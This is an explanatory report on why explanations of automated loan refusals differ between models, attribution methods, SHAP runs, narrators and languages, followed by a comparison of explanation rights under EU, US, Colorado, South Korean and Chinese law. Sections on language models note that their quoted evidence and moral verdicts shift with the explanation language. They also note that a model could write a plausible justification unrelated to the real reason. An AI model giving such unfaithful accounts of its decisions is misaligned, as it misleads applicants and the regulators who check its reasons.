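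In the controlled experiment that the paper describes as its central result, XGBoost and logistic regression models trained on identical data disagreed substantially in 61.9 per cent of comparisons. Pairs of XGBoost models trained on that data with different random seeds always agreed perfectly, but XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling, so each pair was probably the same model trained twice. The tree models in the table, which agreed less closely, are a better guide to what two developers would find.

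Thackshanaramana proposes that a developer compare the reasons from several models that give the same answer, and report an explanation with confidence only if the reasons' average correlation is above 0.7. In a test, a further model agreed 89.2 per cent of the time when the average was above 0.7, and 34.1 per cent when it was below 0.5. The average correlation predicts whether another developer's letter would be similar, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. A's letter about income would score badly next to B's letter about savings, and a lender that withheld it for that reason would be withholding a correct explanation.

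### Different methods and settings

Explanations can differ even when the model is the same. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022), which gave this problem its name, reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 21 had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a refused loan where one method showed that a bankruptcy had pushed the model towards refusal, and another showed that it had pushed the model towards approval.

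The interviewees cared about whether two explanations had the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs. They did not expect the raw numbers to match, because each method uses its own scale. Krishna and colleagues turned the interviewees' concerns into six measures and used them to compare six methods on four datasets.

Agreement between methods varied widely. For a neural network trained on criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several cases, meaning they tended to rank features in opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on the German credit data, which has more features. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. But on photographs divided into regions, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90.

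Practitioners had no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a separate survey, 86 per cent of responses indicated that they relied on arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. The study is several years old and predates most language models that put explanations into words. But a model given one method's table describes only that method's result, so readers do not see where other methods disagree.

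Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. Suppose a third lender's model scores applicants as 2 × income + savings, and an applicant is at −0.5 on income and −2 on savings, where 0 is the average for each. A gradient method measures how fast the score changes with each input, which is 2 for income and 1 for savings, so it ranks income first. Interventional SHAP values measure how much each input contributes to the gap between this applicant's score and the average score, which is −1 for income and −2 for savings, so they rank savings first.

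Changing the settings of a single method can have the same effect. If the lender compares the applicant with the average approved borrower, who is at 1.5 on income and 0 on savings, the SHAP values become −4 for income and −2 for savings. Income now comes first, although the model, the applicant and the method are the same. Both comparisons are valid, but to interpret a letter stating that "savings mattered most", the applicant needs to know which one the lender used.

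Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace such disagreements to five choices. A developer may have to decide what it means for a feature to be absent, which case to compare with, what route to take from that case to the real one, which altered inputs count as nearby, and what quantity to pass back through a neural network. They conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions someone prefers. This is persuasive when the choice is whether to compare an applicant with all applicants or only with approved ones. It is less persuasive when the reader has a definite question. An applicant who asks whether more savings would help at developer A needs to hear that they would not.

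Developers could also train models so that explanation methods agree more often, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. A lender would then not have to choose between conflicting tables, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. It would also mean changing the model to make its explanations agree.

### Different runs

A developer may get different SHAP values each time, even with the same model, method and settings. For many models, the software only estimates the values. It fills in missing inputs from a small sample of other people's records, called the background data, and a new sample can change the result.

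*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that confidently refuses a loan to an applicant, Alice. One run of SHAP gives the loan's amount, its duration and her existing credit as the top three reasons. Another run on the same model and application gives three different reasons: her savings, her checking account and her credit history.

To find out how common such changes are, the researchers used four datasets, two on credit, one on incomes and one on diabetes. They explained each case five times, each time with 100 background records, and compared all ten pairs of runs. They counted a change in the top three features as substantial if it exceeded a threshold based on simulated random rankings. For one type of neural network, the change was substantial in 24 to 30 per cent of pairs on three of the datasets and in 49 per cent on the fourth, Give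 Me Some Credit, which had 45,000 records. On those records, even the most important feature differed in 42.9 per cent of pairs.

Alice's case is therefore possible but not typical. It comes from the German credit data, where the feature that usually ranked first did so in at least about 96 per cent of runs. Rankings could change substantially even when the model was at least 90 per cent certain, not only in borderline decisions.

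Rankings can change easily when several features have similar values. If one run gives debt −0.101 and income −0.099, a shift of a few thousandths reverses their order, and a narrator that must name one main reason will write a different letter. Writing that debt and income counted about equally would avoid this.

The researchers also retrained the models with different random seeds. On the two smaller datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than new background data did, and on the two larger ones it generally changed them less. Two developers with the same small dataset might therefore give different reasons because they used different random seeds, and better SHAP software would not remove that difference.

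Lenders can reduce the variation that comes from sampling. For tree models, they can use an exact algorithm, which gave Thackshanaramana identical values in ten runs. For other models, they can run the software several times and report only the reasons that recur. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 cases once, or roughly ten seconds per case. At that rate, five runs for a refused applicant would take less than a minute.

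Software can also make explanations more repeatable by condensing the background data into a few representative records, so that every run uses nearly the same ones, but this changes what the explanations measure. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, condensing the data greatly reduced the variation between runs. However, in 78 to 90 per cent of comparisons, the top three features differed substantially from those calculated with the full background data. For a decision tree, the figure was 89 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for ordinary random samples.

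### Different narrators and languages

After the calculation, the narrator can change the letter again. Lukassen and colleagues found that the choice of narrator affected the quality of explanations more than the choice between SHAP and LIME did. Developers whose models write reasoning traces also differ in whether they show users the trace or only a summary.

The language of the explanation can matter too. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the same texts in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, checking facts and detecting hate speech. Each model had to classify the text, quote the words that supported its answer, and write an explanation in the requested language, which was either the language of the text or English.

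The language of the explanation changed accuracy by no more than a percentage point, but it did change which words the models quoted. In one Hindi example, the model had to decide whether a woman used an umbrella because it was raining. When it explained its answer in Hindi, it quoted both the rain and the umbrella, and hiding those words changed its answer. When it explained in English, it quoted only the rain, and hiding that did not change its answer.

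Banerjee and colleagues repeated this test on all the texts. If hiding the quoted words changes the model's answer, the answer depended on them. The table shows how often hiding them changed Qwen's answer on Hindi texts, and how often the quoted words alone produced the same answer.

| Task (Qwen, Hindi text) | Explanation language | Hiding the quoted words changed the answer | The quoted words alone gave the same answer |
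|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Hindi | 71.9% | 25.3% |
| | English | 46.1% | 38.7% |
| Fact-checking | Hindi | 57.9% | 33.4% |
| | English | 10.1% | 61.2% |
| Hate speech | Hindi | 61.6% | 31.2% |
| | English | 56.7% | 36.1% |

In all 24 combinations of task, language and model, the quoted words were less necessary and more often sufficient when explanations were in English. Researchers usually count both necessity and sufficiency as signs of faithfulness, so one measure got worse and the other got better. Banerjee and colleagues interpret this as a tidy justification that is no longer tied to what the model used. Their interpretation fits the umbrella example, but the figures also fit a simpler one, that the model picks different pieces of evidence from a text that contains more than it needs.

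On the first two tasks, the words quoted in English explanations usually more closely matched the evidence people had chosen, so an English-speaking auditor might find those explanations more convincing. On hate speech, the quoted words were a closer match in only half of the comparisons. In one Chinese example, a slur led the model to classify the text as hate speech, but the model quoted the slur only when explaining in Chinese, not in English.

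The study's design rules out some other explanations. Rewording the prompt or asking for the explanation before the quotations made much less difference than changing the language. *ICE* (2026) points out that in direct comparisons between languages, differences in faithfulness partly reflect the datasets. The study avoids this problem by holding the text fixed. But it used machine translation for all the non-English texts, and larger models might behave differently.

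With some language models, changing the language also changes the decision. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) tested nine models on moral dilemmas, varying the language of the story and the language of the reasoning separately. On 847 dilemmas from Reddit, switching the reasoning between English and Chinese changed the share of people a model judged to be in the wrong by 7.2 percentage points on average, and switching the language of the story changed it by 3.5 points. Results for 1,048 Chinese dilemmas were similar.

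These averages understate how often individual verdicts changed, because shifts towards harsher verdicts partly cancelled out shifts towards more lenient ones. Each model's highest rate of changed verdicts was between 16 and 37 per cent. In one case, wealthy parents refused to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she took a paternity test. One model's verdict condemned the parents in English but supported them in Chinese.

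The models' priorities stayed more stable than their verdicts. Li and colleagues estimated how much weight each model gave to considerations such as harm, fairness and loyalty. The order of these weights was similar in every condition, with an average correlation of 0.88. The models seem to have weighed much the same things but applied a more lenient standard in Chinese. However, the Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as the English, and some models kept reasoning in Chinese when told to use English. The weights were estimated from the verdicts, so they don't show whether the models' written reasons were equally stable.

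Neither study involved loans, but together they suggest that a lender should not have a language model judge an application again each time someone asks for reasons in another language. It would be safer to produce one explanation alongside the decision and translate it. Translation can also change the meaning. Banerjee and colleagues describe a customer who writes in Hindi that money has left their account but not arrived, which a model shortens in English to a failed transaction. But a translator can look for such changes by comparing the translation with its original, which separately generated explanations don't have.

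### Choosing the most flattering counterfactual

The differences described so far can be unintentional, but a company can also choose among several true explanations to make itself look better. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender that tells a rejected woman she would have been accepted if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but the lender leaves out that the model would also have accepted her if she had been a man.

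Hinns and colleagues call a counterfactual cherry-picked if it is not the best one by the company's own rule. If the lender's rule is to change as few features as possible, it should have told the woman about her gender, because that counterfactual changes one feature instead of two. The definition depends on the company's rule because a lender may have a good reason to leave some features out. Advice to become younger is useless, so a lender could openly exclude age from its advice. The applicant would still need to be told separately if age had affected the decision.

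A company can hide its choice by picking the rule afterwards. In another example from the paper, a 30-year-old woman earns €25,000 in a temporary job, and the model rejects her. Two of the changes that would lead to approval are:

- Her income rises to €28,000 and her gender changes to male.
- Her income rises to €26,000, her job becomes permanent and she is a year older.

The counterfactual that mentions gender is better if the rule is to make the fewest changes, since it needs two and the other needs three. The one about the permanent job is slightly better if the rule is to minimize distance, at 1.025 against 1.044 when every feature is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Both rules are standard, so a lender that looked at the results first could announce the distance rule and appear to have followed it all along.

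To test whether an auditor could catch this, the researchers played both company and auditor, using census data on incomes. The company secretly avoided any counterfactual that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. The auditor had the company's code, model and random seeds, and knew which rule the company claimed to follow. When the company claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, the auditor found better ones within the first ten cases. When it claimed to change as few features as possible, the auditor found no better ones in the first ten cases, but after checking 100 cases, it found 8 with a better counterfactual than the one reported.

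Auditors usually have less access than that. If they don't know the random seeds, they can only compare the general quality of the company's counterfactuals with what the software normally produces. The researchers ran the software with many seeds, both with and without the secret restriction, and compared 100 pairs of runs. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so the cherry-picked explanations looked better than the unrestricted ones. The software stops at the first counterfactual that works, and changing the seed often affected the result more than the restriction did.

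People who have only the letters can rarely detect cherry-picking. They can do so if the letters show a pattern too complicated for the kind of model the company claims to use. For example, a simple linear model cannot make higher income help women and hurt men. Even an auditor who can reproduce every letter exactly cannot tell whether the company tried other seeds or methods and discarded the results. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend that companies commit to their procedure and seeds in advance.

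It is harder to detect that the lender cherry-picked its letters than to detect the dependence on gender that the letters left out. An auditor who can run the lender's model could change only the gender on each application and record how often the decision changes. This would reveal a direct dependence on gender, but it would not prove cherry-picking, and it would miss a model that used gender indirectly, through features such as occupation.

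### Which differences are errors?

Suppose two lenders reject the same applicant, and one gives income as the main reason while the other gives savings. A regulator could first ask each lender to run its explanation again. If the main reason changes while the model and the application stay the same, the lender was wrong to present it as settled. The regulator could then compare each lender's letter with the numbers behind it. A reason that contradicts the numbers, or that appears only in the English version, is an error by the narrator or translator.

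If both letters pass, the lenders may have answered different questions. The regulator could test this by having both lenders use the same method, comparison group and treatment of correlated inputs. If the new letters match, neither original letter was false, but both lenders should have stated what they were measuring. Observational SHAP values would be a poor choice here because they would make A's and B's letters match even though the models use different inputs.

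Any disagreement that remains after these checks probably comes from the models. The regulator can test whether it does by changing one input at a time. If it does, raising only the applicant's savings would increase B's score but not A's, and raising only the income would increase A's score but not B's. Both letters would then be right, and the applicant would have reason to want both, because more savings could lead to a loan from the lender that uses B's model but not from the one that uses A's.

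Language can affect either the explanation or the decision. If a model has already refused an application, its reasons can't depend on the language in which someone later asks about them. If it gives different reasons in Hindi and English, at least one explanation is incomplete or wrong. But if a language model would have approved the same application written in Chinese, the language helped cause the refusal. Two letters with different reasons might then both be faithful, and the fault would be in the decision.

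## What must an explanation contain under different countries' laws?

The EU, the United States, South Korea and China all give a refused loan applicant some right to an explanation. Their laws differ on who must give it, what triggers the duty and how much it must contain. None requires two lenders to give the same reasons, since each lender has to explain only its own decision. The EU's highest court has defined the EU right in some detail, in a case about a phone contract.

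### The Dun & Bradstreet case

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a contract to a woman, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment had found her credit standing too low. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the credit rating company that made the assessment, to give her meaningful information about the logic behind it. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, arguing that the information it had not already disclosed was a trade secret.

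The company had told CK that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand her score. The ruling was final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had already met its obligation, even though CK had received no new information. She challenged that decision in Vienna's Administrative Court.

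That court appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. The expert said the company should give her at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said it should also supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

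The court had good reason to want the explanation checked. According to the information CK had received, her credit standing was very good, yet the phone company had turned her down because it judged her unable to pay €10 a month. If both were correct, she had been given an explanation of a different result from the one that led to the refusal.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, required. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers had argued for years over whether this was a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in recital 71, part of its introduction. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that the article gives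 people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the system works and the result it produced.

A company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, so that the person can understand which data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and in plain language. Neither a formula nor a description of every step in the calculation meets this standard. A lender that sent an applicant its whole random forest would break the law, even though the explanation would be completely faithful. A lender also cannot refuse to explain a decision because its model is too complex.

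The Court derived these requirements from the purpose of the right. Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest automated decisions and give their point of view, which they cannot do properly without knowing the reasons. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision".

In effect, "actually applied" requires an explanation to be faithful. A letter that gives the wrong reason fails the test, no matter how many applicants it convinces. The Court did not specify an explanation method or a way to measure faithfulness. Its wording is hard to reconcile with observational SHAP values, which can attribute part of a refusal to an input that the model ignores.

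### Counterfactuals, checks and trade secrets

The Court suggested that, for profiling of this kind, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. A lender giving this kind of counterfactual explanation might write that it would have approved the same loan over 24 months. The judgment allows the national court to accept such an explanation, but doesn't require one or guarantee that it will comply with the law. A true counterfactual can still leave out what the applicant most needs to know, especially if the lender has picked the one that reflects best on itself.

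The Vienna court also asked whether CK must be able to verify that the explanation matched the decision. The Court ruled only partly in her favour. The GDPR's general right of access lets her check that her personal data are correct. If Dun & Bradstreet sent the phone company a different profile from the one it showed her, she can obtain the profile it sent, and the company has to explain the difference. But the Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum or give her an automatic right to see other people's scores. An applicant who doubts a letter may therefore need someone with more access to test it.

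Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to information if disclosing it would reveal a business secret. In its ruling on trade secrets, the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers information protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's personal data.

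A lender can thus keep its formula from the applicant but may still have to show it to the authority. The authority's staff are bound to secrecy and can demand all the information they need, so they could rerun the model and compare the result with the letter. However, an authority may lack the staff or skills to do that.

### Which European right applies to a loan?

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself such a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The duty to explain can then fall on the agency that calculated the score, as it did on Dun & Bradstreet, rather than the company that turned the customer away. But if a loan officer reviews each recommendation and often departs from it,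 the applicant may have no claim under this rule.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive closes much of that gap. Its rules apply from 20 November 2026 through each member state's national law. For Article 18(8) to apply, the credit assessment need only "involve" automated processing of personal data, as *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) points out. The lender must then give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment on request, including the automated processing's logic, risks, significance and effects on the decision. The applicant can also ask for a person to intervene and for a review of the decision.

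Górski finds the content of this right "anything but clear". "Logic" might mean a notice that the lender used AI, a list of the data that went into the model, the weight of each factor across all applicants, or the reasons for one refusal. Courts had already disagreed about similar wording in the GDPR. An adviser to the Court of Justice in the SCHUFA case wanted both the general weights and the individual reasons. But an Amsterdam appeal court required only the general weights in 2023, and Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view.

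The average weight of each factor across all cases can mislead an applicant about their own case. In Górski's example, income might account for half the weight overall, while credit history decided the applicant's case. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* refers to an explanation of the result as well as of the mechanism, a lender that sent every rejected applicant the same list of weights would be taking a legal risk. Legal experts who assessed explanations against the GDPR in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) also judged a general SHAP chart insufficient without an explanation of the individual case.

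*Article 86* of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of "high-risk" systems, which include systems that assess creditworthiness. A person can ask for an explanation if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The company using the system must then provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated.

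The last paragraph of Article 86 says that the article applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation elsewhere. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. This is convincing for ordinary consumer loans, but the words "to the extent" leave more room for Article 86 to apply to loans outside the directive, such as a business loan to a self-employed person.

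It is also uncertain when Article 86 takes effect. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in areas such as credit were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved them to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Cooley, this was mainly because the technical standards companies need to show compliance were not ready. The delay may not apply to Article 86, which is in the Act's provisions on remedies, outside the chapter of requirements for high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows the general starting date unchanged, and the online edition of Article 86 still gives the date as 2 August 2026.

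On that reading, the right already exists. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that no credit system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. Neither Cooley nor the Future of Privacy Forum addresses this argument. It makes little difference to most loan applicants, because the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive apply in the meantime.

These overlapping rights can require different kinds of explanation. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compared several areas of European law and found that each required different properties of an explanation method. Other researchers have started to score methods against the AI Act, as in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026).

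### Can an applicant contest a refusal with a list of factors?

Under the European test, an explanation must let applicants both understand a decision and contest it. A letter that tells applicants their income and debt counted against them may meet the first requirement but still give them no grounds for claiming that the refusal was wrong.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, make this argument formally. They separate contesting a decision from recourse, which means finding out what to change in order to be accepted next time. Someone who seeks recourse takes the refusal as correct. Someone who contests it has to show a mistake, and the authors measure mistakes by the lender's own standard. Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with the features x will repay, and let τ be the lowest probability the lender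 accepts. The correct decision is then

d(x) = 1 (approve) if p(x) > τ, and 0 (refuse) otherwise.

The lender relies on a model's estimate of p(x) and on the data in its files, which may be wrong. Suppose it approves anyone with more than an 80 per cent chance of repaying. If people with the applicant's record repay 85 per cent of the time but the model's estimate is 75 per cent, the lender rejects an applicant it should have approved under its own rule.

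Common explanation methods cannot reveal that mistake. Suppose the attribution method LIME indicates that requesting a larger loan would have raised the applicant's chance of approval. If larger loans are riskier, the model must be misjudging some similar application, but it may still be right about this one. Most models misjudge some applications, so the lender has no reason to reverse the refusal.

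A counterfactual has the same weakness. Suppose it shows that the model would have approved an almost identical applicant. If the two deserve the same treatment, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be approving the other applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model's decision rarely changes. They discuss Shapley values only in a footnote, where they judge a counterfactual version to be even weaker because it relies on the model's output for cases far from the applicant's.

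They argue that other kinds of evidence can overturn a refusal, the simplest being proof of a factual error. If the lender's file gives the applicant's income as €22,000, but a payslip shows €27,000 and the model approves the corrected application, the lender could defend the refusal only by doubting its own model. Applicants should therefore be able to see their data and try a limited number of alternative inputs.

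An applicant may also have relevant evidence that the model never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. The argument for considering it rests on the principle that people should base their beliefs on all the available evidence. Because the model cannot take the contract into account, the applicant would have to persuade the lender that it matters enough to change the decision.

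Freiesleben and colleagues' remaining proposal is that lenders report a minimum chance of error for each applicant, based on the many equally good models the lender could have trained. Suppose a lender trains 20 such models, of which 14 refuse the applicant and 6 approve. If refusal is correct, 6 of the models are wrong, and if approval is correct, 14 are. A model picked at random from the 20 therefore has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about this applicant.

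The 30 per cent figure shows that the result depended heavily on an arbitrary choice of model. It is not the chance that the refusal is wrong, because if refusal is the correct decision, all 14 models that refused were right. An applicant could fairly object to that arbitrariness, but would still not know which result was correct.

Freiesleben and colleagues think that the GDPR "arguably" gives people access to all of this already. The right to express a point of view could cover new evidence, and an explanation could let people try other inputs or learn how far equally good models disagree. They accept that this would cost lenders money and might expose trade secrets. But they argue that a right to contest means little without such access, and that a lender unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. No court in the cases described here has adopted this reading.

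### Replies to the argument

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are nearly as pessimistic about a single counterfactual, which they consider an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. But they say software can easily produce counterfactuals without access to the model's internals, and people without statistical training find them intuitive. They propose letting applicants test a limited number of their own counterfactuals. A woman who suspects that her sex affected a lender's decision could change only that entry and see whether the decision changes, regardless of what the lender's letter said.

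Freiesleben and colleagues recommend something similar. Both proposals would give the applicant access to the model, whereas the Court of Justice has so far required only an explanation of it. Access would have to be limited, because enough queries could reveal how a lender's model works.

Górski rejects technical explanations for consumers altogether. He calls it a "regulatory fiction" when a lender sends an applicant weights or formulas, because the lender complies on paper but the applicant learns nothing usable. A judge has to justify a ruling with facts, law and argument, but doesn't have to describe the brain activity behind it. Even a judge who follows an expert's opinion must say more than that the expert decided. Górski wants lenders to justify refusals in the same way, by setting out the facts of the application, the applicable rules and contract terms, and the reasoning that connects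 them.

Applicants would find such a letter easier to dispute. But a lender, or a language model it uses, could write a good justification for a refusal that happened for some other reason. That letter would be plausible but not faithful, and it would not describe the principles "actually applied". The comparison with a judge works better if a person reconsiders the application and takes responsibility for the reasons, as the Consumer Credit Directive allows applicants to request.

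There is also a case for keeping attributions, because they can show an applicant what to check. If the letter gives €15,000 of debt as a main reason and the applicant owes €5,000, they know which figure to correct and can get a bank statement to prove it. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* concludes that explainable AI is legally necessary if disclosures are to support a challenge, but insufficient without safeguards such as genuine human oversight.

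Attributions matter more when the complaint is about discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues chose not to cover. If an explanation attributed 40 per cent of a rejection to the applicant's age (an example adapted from Górski), it might be strong evidence in court even if the model had predicted the risk correctly.

The legal experts in *The explanation dialogues* found that the methods they saw gave people too little information to act on, and they preferred a combination of general and individual explanations. They disagreed about whether a statement of what would have changed the result was suitable for contesting it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Edwards and Veale, argues that even a correct attribution fails as an explanation if it does not help the person challenge the decision or get wrong data corrected. It adds that in India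 the person may be reading the explanation in a second language on a basic phone.

### The United States: specific reasons

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before they used machine learning. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, apply whether a person, a simple scorecard or a neural network made the decision. A lender generally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. If the lender refuses credit, the notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Federal regulators enforce the rules, and applicants can sue.

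A lender must give its real reasons, and citing its internal standards or a failure to reach the qualifying score is not enough. If it uses a scoring system, it can name only factors that the system scored, and it cannot leave out a principal one. The official commentary on Regulation B advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Lenders do not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so the whole explanation could be "length of loan" and "checking account balance." Applicants have no right under these rules to a counterfactual or to an account of how the system works.

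The commentary also allows more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. These two methods can give different reasons. In the earlier example, the lender scores people as 2 × income + savings, and the applicant has −0.5 on income and −2 on savings, where 0 is the average. Suppose people who only just passed average 1 on income and 0 on savings.

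| Comparison group | Shortfall from income | Shortfall from savings | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1 | 2 | Savings |
| People who only just passed | 3 | 2 | Income |

Both letters would comply. American law therefore permits the same lender, with the same model, to give an applicant either reason first.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued two circulars on how these rules apply to AI, but has since withdrawn them. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed refusals based on complex algorithms and stated that a lender could not use a model so opaque that the lender could not give specific reasons. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form when it was not the real one. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty to give specific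 reasons remains because it comes from the Act and the regulation, but lenders have lost an official statement of what it means for AI, which applicants could also quote.

Trade secrets are less of an obstacle here than under the GDPR, because a lender can give its reasons without revealing its formula. Where the law doesn't require reasons, trade secrecy can prevent an explanation. Górski cites a Wisconsin case about COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The courts accepted that the program could stay unexplained because the sentence had a separate rationale.

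### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before its main duties took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May, covers decisions on lending, jobs, housing, insurance and several other matters. It applies when an automated system's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome, so a loan officer's involvement does not exempt the lender.

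The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), still gives the January date.

Within 30 days of a refusal, the lender must send the applicant a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The lender must also explain how to request further details, including the system's name, version and developer, and the kinds and sources of personal data it used. The applicant can correct inaccurate data, but not a prediction or score, and can ask for a person to reconsider the decision where that is "commercially reasonable".

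Colorado's law requires that the person who reviews a refusal have access to the "principal factors" behind the system's output, but it does not expressly require the lender to tell the applicant which factors counted most. The attorney general's rules, due by 1 January 2027, could add that requirement. Federal law already requires lenders to give applicants the reasons for a refusal. If the federal notice also meets Colorado's requirements, the lender does not need to send another, so a single letter could give the reasons under federal law and the system's role under state law.

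A lender in Colorado may withhold trade secrets as long as it tells the applicant it has done so. In the EU, a regulator or court would decide how much the applicant sees. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's notice and review duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

Notices must also be reasonably accessible to people with limited English. This will matter to lenders that use language models to write explanations, because a model that writes a separate explanation in Spanish may give different reasons from the English one. A model that only words the letter probably falls outside the law, because the routine communication of decisions does not count as a consequential decision.

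### South Korea: results, criteria and training data

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places special duties on businesses that develop "high-impact" AI or use it to provide products and services. The Act defines this as AI that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in certain areas, such as loan screening.

Article 34 requires these businesses to draw up and carry out a plan for explaining the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data, but only as far as is technically feasible. A developer might therefore argue that its neural network can be explained only roughly. In the EU, by contrast, the Court of Justice has ruled that complexity does not remove the duty to explain.

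Unlike the other laws here, the Act refers to training data. Huang and Grote distinguish contesting a single decision from asking whether an institution should use a model at all, and training data are mostly relevant to the second. An applicant in Seoul who learned that a lender had trained its model on 1,000 German loans from the 1970s would have good reason to object to the model, but would still not know why it rejected their application.

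The Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the Act. It can order a business to correct a violation, and it can impose a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000) if the business disobeys. It has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

Loan applicants have a more direct right under an older law, the Credit Information Act, which the Financial Services Commission oversees. Article 36-2 lets people ask credit agencies and certain lenders whether they used an automated assessment and, if so, for its result, its main criteria and an outline of the information it was based on. They can then submit information in their favour, have wrong or outdated information corrected, and ask for a new assessment. Favourable information and corrections are two of the kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues consider strong enough to overturn a decision.

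### China: a right to ask and a right to refuse

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and their results to be fair. If such a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, they can demand an explanation from the organisation that controls the processing of their data. The law's definition of automated decision-making includes programs that assess a person's credit status, and a refused loan would probably count as a major effect.

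The article does not specify what the explanation must contain. A lender could offer a list of factors, a counterfactual or a general description of its system, and the applicant would have to ask a regulator or court whether that was enough. The article has no equivalent of the American ban on citing a failed score or the European requirement to describe the principles actually applied.

The same article gives the applicant a right to refuse a decision made solely by automated means. This right may be more useful than the explanation, because the applicant can use it without proving a mistake. The lender would then have to involve a person, although it could still deny the loan.

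The Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates enforcement with other government departments. An applicant can sue if an organisation rejects a request. Organisations must also assess how automated decision-making would affect people before using it, and keep a record of the assessment for at least three years. A regulator could compare that record with the explanation an applicant later received.

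### The laws compared

| Law | Who explains | What triggers the duty | What the explanation contains | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR | Lender or credit agency | Request after a solely automated decision with serious effects | Procedure and principles actually applied, in plain language | Data protection authorities, courts |
| EU: Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Lender | Request where the credit assessment involved automated processing | Logic, risks, significance and effects on the decision | National authorities, courts |
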